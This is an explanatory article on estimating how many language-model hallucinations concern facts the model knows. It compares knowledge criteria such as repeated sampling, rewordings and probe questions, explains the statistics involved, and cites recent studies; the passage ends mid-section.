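# How often language model hallucinations occur on facts the model knows

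## What counts as an error on a known fact

Sometimes a language model gives a false answer because it never learned the fact. Other times it gets a question wrong that it answers correctly when the surrounding text is slightly different. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small open model. Asked which ocean the Java Trench is part of, the model correctly answered "Indian Ocean" when the question followed three ordinary questions with correct answers. It answered "Pacific Ocean" when the question instead followed an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, with one worked example.

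The share of errors that occur on known facts matters because these errors may need a different fix from errors on missing facts. A model that lacks a fact needs new information, from a search engine, a document or more training. When the model has the fact but doesn't use it, a different prompt or a second attempt may be enough to retrieve it.

Here, a hallucination is a false factual answer that the model states without signalling doubt. This excludes "I don't know" and guesses that the model marks as guesses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for this narrow meaning because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. Among text-related papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in their titles, they found that only 35% defined the term as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors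 they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. Counting refusals as errors will tend to lower the share of errors that fall on known facts, since models presumably decline more often on facts they don't know.

A known-fact error is a hallucination about a fact that the same model passes a stated test of knowing, called the knowledge criterion. If the model fails that test, the hallucination is an ignorance error. A study's figures mean little without this criterion. Simhi and colleagues use HK+ for hallucinations despite knowledge and HK− for those without it, while Kim and colleagues use the terms semantic illusions and confabulations. Their tests differ, so their labels are not exactly equivalent.

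Here, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it passes the test for that fact. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from the outside whether a fact that a model never produces is absent from the model or stored but inaccessible. An error classified as ignorance may therefore involve a stored fact that the chosen test was too weak to bring out.

### Tests of knowledge

Several of these tests depend on how a model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the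 draws are. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose that only "Indian" and "Pacific" are in play, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 they become 55% and 45%. Greedy decoding would give "Indian" every time. Simhi and colleagues used greedy decoding for both of the Java Trench answers, so an unlucky draw cannot explain the wrong one. The change of prompt altered which answer was the most probable.

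Six knowledge criteria account for most of the evidence:

| Criterion | The model counts as knowing a fact if |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples | it answers the same question correctly in enough of several tries |
| Rewordings | it answers correctly when the wording, the instruction or the decoding changes |
| Source context | it supplies the fact after text like that in which it probably learned it |
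| Multiple choice | it picks the right answer from a list |
| Internal probe | a small classifier can tell right from wrong answers by the model's internal activations |
| Presence in training data | the fact appears in the text that developers used for training |

Even two criteria based on the model's answers can classify the same fact differently. Simhi and colleagues take one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They count a fact as known if all six are right and as unknown if none is, and they exclude everything in between. Kim and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gets it right even once under any of the conditions they try. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, it would get six out of six less than 0.1% of the time, but at least one right in ten tries 97% of the time. A false answer from this model would therefore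 almost always count as an error on a known fact under Kim and colleagues' rule. Under Simhi and colleagues' rule, the question would be excluded about 88% of the time and classed as unknown about 12% of the time.

Lenient tests can count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers will be right at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time, and it has a one-in-four chance of answering a four-option multiple-choice question correctly on the first try. Strict tests can miss facts the model knows. A model that gives a fact correctly nine times in ten still fails the six-out-of-six test nearly half the time. Kim and colleagues point out that adding a rewording to a lenient test can turn an apparent ignorance error into a known-fact error but never the reverse, because any right answer already observed still counts. They call their labels diagnostics,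 not intrinsic properties of the model.

The last two criteria in the table don't require the model to answer correctly. A fact may appear in the training text without the model retaining it in a usable form, and a classifier may detect a signal in the activations that the model doesn't use when it answers. Meeting either criterion therefore shows only that the information was available at some point, not that the model can state it.

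### Two rates that reports confuse

A study that has sorted facts into known and unknown can report two different percentages. The known-fact share is the fraction of all errors that concern known facts, or P(known | error). The known-fact error rate is the fraction of known facts that the model gets wrong under a given prompt, or P(error | known). The range of 4% to 24% that Simhi and colleagues report is a known-fact error rate, because its denominator is the facts that passed their test. It does not mean that at most 24% of hallucinations concern known facts.

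Bayes' theorem connects the two rates:

known-fact share = P(known) × P(error | known) / P(error)

The denominator is the overall error rate, which adds up the errors on known and on unknown facts:

P(error) = P(known) × P(error | known) + P(unknown) × P(error | unknown)

The error rate on known facts can differ widely from the share of all errors that involve known facts. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 8,000 of 10,000 questions and gets 5% of those wrong, which makes 400 known-fact errors. It gets 90% of the other 2,000 wrong, which makes 1,800 ignorance errors. The known-fact share is 400 out of 2,200, or 18%. A stronger model that knows 9,500 of the answers and has the same two error rates makes 475 known-fact errors and 450 ignorance errors, so its known-fact share is 475 out of 925, or 51%.

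The stronger model handles known facts as well as the weaker one does, and it makes fewer than half as many errors in total. A much larger share of its errors are on known facts because it has fewer unknown facts left to get wrong. A rising share alone therefore doesn't show that newer models have become worse at using what they know.

Dividing known-fact errors by ignorance errors makes the dependence easier to see:

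known-fact errors / ignorance errors = [P(known) / P(unknown)] × [P(error | known) / P(error | unknown)]

In the example, the second bracket is about 0.056 for both models. The first bracket rises from 4 to 19, which accounts for the whole change.

A study's choice of questions can change the share just as much. If the weaker model were given a harder set, of which it knew only 2,000 answers in 10,000, and both error rates stayed the same, it would make 100 known-fact errors and 7,200 ignorance errors, and the share would fall to a little over 1%. Refusals also affect the share. If the weaker model answered the original questions but said "I don't know" more often, so that it gave false answers on only 30% of the facts it lacks, it would make 600 ignorance errors instead of 1,800. Its share would rise from 18% to 40%, with no change in its errors on the facts it knows.

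Someone deciding how far to trust a model on facts it knows needs the known-fact error rate. A developer choosing between adding a search tool and improving recall needs the share of errors that are on known facts, measured on the kinds of questions users will ask.

### Why a leaderboard cannot give the share

Ordinary public rankings of factual accuracy score each question only once, which limits what they can show about errors on known facts. A current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company checked them against leading models to keep the set hard. Each question has one short answer, such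 as a name, a date or a number. The model gets no documents or search tool, and the prompt says to answer only if confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of its test on 27 October. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones, leaving 3,000. Its method page lists one repeat for this test, so each model gets each question once. Models that reason before answering run at temperature 0.6 unless their developer recommends another value, so their one answer to each question is randomly sampled.

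Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test yields three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

On 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 10% partially correct or unattempted. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 69%, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions it didn't answer fully correctly, including refusals. This differs from both rates above, and its calculation doesn't test whether the model knew the facts.

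A 22% error rate on 3,000 questions is 660 wrong answers. The two hypothetical models below would both get the same scores as Claude Fable 5.1. For simplicity, neither gets an unknown fact right by luck.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| Correct answers | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| Wrong answers on known facts | 60 | 460 |
| Wrong answers on unknown facts | 600 | 200 |
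| Partially correct or unattempted | 300 | 300 |
| Known-fact error rate | 3% | 18% |
| Known-fact share | 9% | 70% |

Model A and Model B tie on every leaderboard measure, even though Model A mostly needs new information and Model B mostly needs better access to the information it has. The leaderboard gives P(error) but neither of the other two quantities in the formula. Accuracy is not a substitute for P(known), because it excludes known facts that the model got wrong during the test and, with real models, includes some lucky guesses.

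The launch post for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes its hallucination rate as a measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This assumes that every wrong answer is an ignorance error. Mistral's "Pacific Ocean" would then be a guess by a model that does not know where the Java Trench is, although the same model names the right ocean under another prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the November leaderboard, 4%, so when it failed to give a correct answer, it seldom gave a false one. As with any other model, it is still unclear whether the few false answers it did give concerned facts it knew.

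Rerunning the whole test and comparing totals would not settle the matter either. Jackson and colleagues did this ten times with a sample of models and found that the net score barely moved, with a standard deviation below 0.005. They use this to justify running the test once, which is reasonable for ranking models. But the total can stay steady even if a model misses partly different questions each time. A model that misses 660 questions in every run might miss the same 660 each time, or the same 500 plus a changing set of 160. To tell these cases apart, a study has to record the answer to each question in every run and check whether the model ever gets the missed ones right.

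## Asking the same question many times

The simplest way to find out whether a model ever correctly answers a question it has missed is to ask it again. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It gave the wrong answer, "Caerleon", 29 times and the right answer, "Blaenavon", once. They also asked it for the only letter that appears in no US state's name. It gave the right answer, Q, 15 times and answered X the other 15 times.

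If one right answer is enough to count as knowing, the model knows both facts. The evidence is much stronger for the letter, because a model guessing at random among 26 letters would say Q about once in 30 tries, not 15 times. But a model that merely knew some towns in southeast Wales could easily say Blaenavon once. Estimates of the known-fact share from repeated sampling depend heavily on how a study treats cases like Blaenavon.

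### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted 81,700 questions by how often a model got them right. The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. It was a base model, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact from the open database Wikidata, such as where a person was born or which country a place is in.

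Because a base model needs to see the expected format, they put four worked examples before each question. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples, and for each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which they sorted as follows:

| Category | Rule | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 greedy answers are right | 19,528 | 24% |
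| MaybeKnown | Between 1 and 9 greedy answers are right | 20,674 | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 13,825 | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 27,673 | 34% |

The shares here follow from the counts. The paper's own summary gives slightly different ones: 24%, 23%, 17% and 36%.

PaLM 2-S got 41,498 questions wrong in all ten greedy answers, and for 33% of these it gave the right answer in at least one sample. That leaves out the greedy errors on MaybeKnown facts. If m is the average fraction of greedy answers that are wrong on MaybeKnown questions, the share of all greedy errors that fall on facts the model got right at least once is

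(0.253m + 0.169) / (0.253m + 0.169 + 0.339)

By definition, m is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the share is between 36% and 54%. If the model answers MaybeKnown questions incorrectly half the time, the share is 47%.

This result comes from one older model, which gave the right greedy answer less than half the time. By Bayes' theorem, a model that knows more of the answers would have a different mix of errors. The four categories have stayed useful longer than the percentages. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses them to determine what a model knows before training.

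Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. Some questions in the Unknown category therefore probably belong in a higher category.

They also tested whether the categories were meaningful by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) and then asking it questions that were not in that set. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of the four categories, it answered 98% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. Since the training examples did not contain the test facts, the model must already have had most of the MaybeKnown facts in some form. It is much more doubtful that it had the WeaklyKnown facts. If m is one half,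 WeaklyKnown facts make up 27% of all greedy errors and MaybeKnown facts 20%, so more than half of the errors that appear to be on known facts would come from the category with the weakest evidence of knowledge.

### Patterns in the wrong answers

A count of right answers ignores what the model says when it is wrong. Orgad and colleagues used the wrong answers as well. They took 30 samples at temperature 1 for each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions, and looked for these patterns:

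| Pattern | Rule over 30 answers |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half are the same wrong answer |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less |
| Many answers | There are more than 10 different answers |

The patterns can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues chose 30 samples because the share of questions with at least one right answer levelled off at about that number.

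They split the "consistently incorrect" and "many answers" patterns according to whether the right answer ever appears. The Welsh town question is a consistently incorrect case in which the right answer does appear. Another is a question about which French Canadian became prime minister of Canada in 1968. The model answered Jean Chrétien 21 times and Pierre Elliott Trudeau, the right answer, four times. Asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the model named more than 20 different people. The right answer, Frederick Forsyth, came up once, no more often than most of the wrong names. This is consistent with guessing, and a model could guess Forsyth because he is a famous thriller writer. But a classifier trained on the model's internal activations often picked out the rare right answer from the 30 answers, which suggests that some of these right answers were not just luck.

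How common each pattern is depends on the questions. Orgad and colleagues report results only for patterns that occur at least 30 times in a test set. On TriviaQA, every pattern meets this threshold for all four models they tested. On Winobias, where the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, the "many answers" pattern does not meet it for any model, since there are only two possible answers.

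Their results also show how often greedy decoding gives the right answer within each pattern:

| Pattern on TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 98% | 88% | 98% | 93% |
| Two competing answers | 48% | 32% | 44% | 43% |
| Many answers, right at least once | 38% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 3% | 11% | 6% | 12% |

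If "known" means right in at least half of the samples, the top row shows an error rate of 2% to 12% on the less securely known facts. On questions where all 30 samples were right, the greedy answer was right too.

If a study counts a fact as known only when most sampled answers to the same question under the same prompt are right, it will find few errors on known facts under greedy decoding. The right answer is then usually also the most probable one, so greedy decoding will usually produce it.

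### How often a lucky guess looks like knowledge

Suppose that a model lacks a fact but has a chance p of guessing it on each try. The chance of at least one hit in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance per try of guessing a fact it doesn't know, it has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of guessing right at least once in 30 tries. Counting one right answer as knowledge would therefore misclassify about four in five such facts as known.

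Researchers call the fraction of questions with at least one right answer in k tries pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper about training models to reason, defines it as the average of the expression above over all questions, with p as the model's chance of answering each one correctly. Nothing in that formula separates a lucky guess from a fact that the model recalls only occasionally. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers, with n larger than k, and count the c that are right. They then compute

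1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one right one.

The type of answer largely determines how far luck can go. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the model has narrowed the answer to a set of equally likely candidates:

| Answer | Chance per try | At least one hit in 10 tries | In 30 tries | In 100 tries |
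|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year, narrowed to one decade | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| A country, narrowed to 20 | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| A town, narrowed to 100 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| A rare name, one of 1,000 candidates | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Real guesses are less even than this, which usually makes lucky hits less common. If half the questions in a test had a 10% chance of a hit per try and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but only 48% of the questions would get a hit in 30 tries. A low temperature also reduces lucky hits. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to one wrong answer and 5% to each of eight others, one of which is right. At temperature 1, it would give the right answer at least once in 30 tries 79% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.7% per try, and the chance of at least one hit in 30 tries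 falls to 18%.

Taking many samples can undo that protection. Gekhman and colleagues took 160 samples per question at temperature 0.5. With that many, a success rate of one in 400 per sample would put a third of the unknown facts into WeaklyKnown. They found the same proportion of WeaklyKnown facts among questions with ten wrong greedy answers. The number of WeaklyKnown facts alone therefore can't show that the model knew them, though this calculation doesn't prove that they were guesses.

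Their counts by type of question fit the idea that luck played a part. Among the questions that PaLM 2-S got wrong in all ten greedy answers, the share with at least one right sample was much higher where few answers are possible:

| Question | Right in at least one sample |
|---|---|
| Which country is it located in? | 58% |
| What type of music does the artist play? | 49% |
| Where was the person born? | 26% |
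| Who is the person married to? | 25% |
| Who performed the work? | 13% |

The model may have known more about countries than about performers, so luck may not explain the whole difference. The music and marriage questions give clearer evidence of luck. By a strict test of knowledge, the model did better on marriage, giving the right greedy answer all ten times for 22% of the marriage questions and 3% of the music questions. By a lenient test, it did better on music, giving at least one right answer in 170 for 74% of the music questions and 56% of the marriage questions. Musical genres are few and easy to guess, but they also overlap, so an exact-match grader may have rejected some reasonable answers.

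### Controls for guessing

Requiring a majority of answers to be correct excludes most lucky guesses. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be right, which means at least five if all eight are gradable. A guess with a 5% chance per try passes this test about once in 65,000 questions, and one with a 25% chance passes about 3% of the time. But a fact the model recalls on 30% of tries fails 94% of the time. Calderon and colleagues could use such a strict rule because, besides repeating the question, they also gave the model the text around the fact.

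Another control is to subtract the hits that guessing would produce. *CLADE* (2026) shows how this works for multiple choice. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, had to pick which of five diseases a drug was linked to, for facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name. It was right 25.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. With c for the chance rate, the corrected share of known facts is

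(accuracy − c) / (1 − c) = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) = 6.4%

The same correction works for repeated sampling if c becomes the chance of at least one correct guess. Suppose a model answers 85% of a set of questions correctly at least once in 30 tries, and has a 5% chance of guessing each answer on each try. Luck alone would give 79%, so the corrected share is about 30%. But in free-form questions nobody knows the guessing rate exactly, and with many tries, small errors in that rate change the result a lot.

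Questions about events that happened after a model's training can supply an estimate. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about such events for OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text is public. They first asked three sizes of the model each question 11 times without answer options, and dropped the question if any of the 33 answers was right. Given the answer options for the remaining questions, the largest model still chose correctly about 44% of the time. A model can evidently do quite well on multiple choice by ruling out unlikely options, even if it has never encountered the fact.

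The largest model also tended to repeat its choices on these unseen events. Its most common choice made up about 79% of its answers to a typical question. A majority threshold would therefore not remove every guess, because a model can repeatedly give the same plausible answer, which is sometimes right. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit such educated guesses when they chose their facts by excluding answers that a reader could guess from the preceding text. They also switched off thinking when testing whether a model had stored a fact.

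Choosing questions with many possible answers reduces the problem, because even an educated guess is then unlikely to be right. But it also narrows the result, since a known-fact share measured on questions about spouses and authors may not hold for questions about countries or dates.

### Facts that repeated sampling misses

Repeated sampling can also miss facts that a model has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with models that can answer either directly or after thinking (generating text to work towards an answer). They drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Comparing the two modes of the same model keeps its stored knowledge fixed.

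The two test sets were SimpleQA-Verified, which has 1,000 difficult factual questions, and a sample of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, the collection used in the PaLM 2-S study. The sample was limited to four kinds of fact with unambiguous answers and many possible values. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gain often grew with the number of tries, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k in some cases. So a large share of the questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly with thinking got no right answer in the same number of tries without it.

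To summarise each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gain from thinking over every number of tries, k, from 1 to 100, weighting each gain by k. Results at more than 50 tries therefore carry about three quarters of the weight. Weaker models gained more on this score, which the researchers take as a sign that those models use what they store less effectively. But lucky guesses also become more likely with more tries. Giving both modes the same number of tries partly controls for this, though thinking might still improve the guesses by narrowing the candidates.

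Several of their results suggest that better guessing doesn't fully explain the improvement. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", which contains no clue to the answer, repeated to match the length of the original thinking. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its normal thinking, the model reached 27.9% and 56.9%. Repeating the sentence also worked better than using it once, so the gain didn't come only from switching on the thinking mode. The extra computation appears to help the model retrieve the answer, though on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

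The content of the thinking matters as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the related facts from its thinking, removed the one that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead. Across both test sets, supplying recalled facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking.

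Working out an answer in several steps probably does not explain most of the improvement, since 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The gain was not clearly larger on the more complex questions, but there were too few for a precise comparison.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. The repeated sentence also produced the correct year. But a model that had narrowed the date to a decade would almost certainly hit the correct year at least once in 100 tries, so a question like this provides little evidence about recall at high k.

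Thinking can also make a model miss an answer it is able to give. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably cause both more false statements and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap was smaller but remained.

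A model that gets a question wrong in every sample may still know the fact. All 100 tries without thinking use the same prompt and the same way of producing an answer, and if that combination rarely produces the fact, more samples will do little to reveal it.

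## Rewording questions the model got wrong

Some researchers reword the questions a model got wrong and ask them again to see if it can answer them. The fraction it then gets right directly estimates the known-fact share. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead starts with questions the model got right and looks for rewordings that make it fail, so its results bear on the known-fact error rate.

### Semantic illusions and confabulations

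Kim and colleagues re-asked questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short answers. They tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without documents or a search tool. For each question they varied three things:

- **Wording.** They used 30 paraphrases, which they generated with AI tools and checked for hints about the answer.
- **Instruction.** Three instructions asked for the answer alone, for example "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." A second version of the test added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.
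- **Decoding.** They used greedy decoding and four sampling settings. These combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with a cutoff of 0.80 or 0.95, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold that much of the probability.

Every combination of the three makes 450 conditions per question, or 600 with the fourth instruction. If the model got the original question wrong, its answers under the other conditions determined the label:

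| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one condition produces the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | No condition produces the right answer, but the model voices doubt in at least one |
| Confabulation | Every condition produces a false answer stated without doubt |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in their memory.

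The paper gives these shares for the two models and two question sets together, based on ten variants per question. The last column follows from the others and leaves out expressed uncertainty, as the definition of hallucination requires:

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty | Semantic illusions among hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask for the answer alone | 62% | 36% | 2% | 63% |
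| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |

One extra instruction raises the apparent known-fact share from 63% to 94% for the same models and questions, because of the labelling rule. If a model confidently gives a false answer to the original question but says "I don't know" under even one of the other conditions, the question moves from confabulation to expressed uncertainty and is no longer counted as a hallucination. The original answer was still false and confident, however, and if these questions stay in the denominator, the share is 62% without the extra instruction and 64% with it. That small rise is what one would expect from giving the models more chances to be right.

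The rule can also err in the other direction, by applying the label "semantic illusion" when a model declines the original question and gets a rewording right, even though it never gave a false answer to the original. This probably matters little here, because the prompt asked for a best guess and the models rarely declined unless the instructions invited them to.

Kim and colleagues built their question set to cover all the categories, so the mix of labels partly reflects which questions they selected. Neither 63% nor 94% is therefore an estimate of how common known-fact errors are on TriviaQA or SimpleQA. Kim and colleagues also don't break the shares down by model or by source. The shares may well differ between the two sources, since a model is likely to lack more of the facts in the harder one.

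### What ten rewordings can establish

One right answer is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion, so trying more rewordings can move errors from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse. The share of errors classified as confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share where the model cannot produce the right answer.

In practice the labels change little after about ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from their 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. The proportion of confabulations that became semantic illusions levelled off, ranging from 18% to 24%. At ten paraphrases, agreement with the full set reached about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

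κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With labels in the proportions 62%, 36% and 2%, chance agreement is about 51%, so a kappa of 0.8 means that about 90% of the labels match. The labels were also fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama's answers were identical in only 34% of comparisons between settings, but the labels agreed in 85%.

This stability shows that another researcher using ten similar paraphrases would sort most questions the same way, but not that the sorting separates known facts from unknown ones. If a model has a modest chance of guessing the answer, it will usually guess right on at least one of ten paraphrases, and another 20 won't change the label.

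How often the rewordings succeed is more informative about what the model knows. For each semantic illusion, Kim and colleagues calculated the fraction of the 30 paraphrases that the model answered correctly. The median was 0.17 for Gemma (about five paraphrases) and 0.13 for Llama (about four). These medians exclude confabulations, which would lower them because their fraction is zero by definition.

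So on at least half of the questions that count as known under this test, the models gave the wrong answer to more than four in five paraphrases. Some of these facts may be stored but hard to recall, while others may be lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing the answer on each paraphrase, as when it has narrowed a date to one decade, would get at least four out of 30 right about 35% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would do so about 6% of the time. Luck is therefore a good explanation only for questions whose answers are fairly easy to guess.

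Under a stricter criterion that required a model to answer most of the paraphrases correctly, fewer than half of the semantic illusions would still count as known. The known-fact share would fall from 63% to about a third at most.

Kim and colleagues did check that the paraphrases were not giving the answers away. For each one, they compared the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question:

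ΔI = log P(answer | paraphrase) − log P(answer | original question)

If the paraphrases contained hints, this difference would tend to be positive. It centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints probably don't explain the recovered answers. The model could still have guessed some of them correctly.

### Unstable answers or known facts

Another way to test the labels is to check whether they predict which errors other methods can fix. Kim and colleagues ran published methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations on the same questions, showing each method only the original wording. Methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

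The labels therefore carry over to methods that involve no paraphrasing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error are distinct and that semantic illusions can often be fixed with little effort. But guessing could produce the same pattern. When the right answer is among the few that a model tends to give, almost any disturbance has some chance of producing it, whether the model recalls the fact or is choosing among plausible candidates. The correction rates are good evidence that the answers are unstable, but weaker evidence that the model knows the facts.

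Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, interpret the same kind of instability much more cautiously. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered. When asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy.

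On Med-HALT, the set of medical questions that includes this one, three older open models (GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia-12B and BLOOM-7.1B) scored 28% to 29%. Changing the format moved each score by well under one percentage point on average, yet each model changed its answers on 50% to 56% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same models changed 18% to 23% of their answers. Most of their errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the format changed, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions from their training text.

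To separate the two cases, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the chance that two randomly chosen formats give the same answer. If it is at least 0.8, they call the answer consistent, and a wrong one is a persistent error. If it is lower, they call the answer random, even when it happens to be right under the usual format. For a model that switches between two answers, giving one of them a fraction q of the time, the chance of a match is roughly

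q² + (1 − q)²

The score reaches 0.8 only when the model gives the same answer at least 89% of the time. A typical semantic illusion for Gemma, where the model answers correctly 17% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, would score 0.72. A typical one for Llama would score 0.77. Both would count as randomness under this rule, although Kim and colleagues count them as knowledge.

Ganesh and colleagues avoid saying what a model knows. They argue that a user faces the same harm whether the model is guessing or has trouble producing a fact it holds. That is reasonable for someone auditing a product, but a developer also needs to know whether to add information or improve recall. For that, the success rate and the pattern of answers both matter. A model that answers 25 of 30 paraphrases correctly almost certainly has the fact, while one that answers a single paraphrase correctly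 and gives a dozen different wrong answers to the others probably doesn't.

Recovery rates can be very high when the knowledge is already well established. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested only facts that the model had answered correctly under two wordings. After a simulated user pressed the model into a false answer, they asked again in a fresh conversation and got the right answer in 78% to 97% of cases.

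### Passing both probe questions and still choosing wrongly

Another design keeps the original question and asks separately about the facts needed to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question asks the model whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Both men fit the description until the last detail, which rules out Einstein.

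The original question has two probe questions: "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and "Did Edward Witten receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" The model answers each in a separate conversation, without web search. If it answers both correctly but chooses Einstein on the original question, that counts as a known-fact error.

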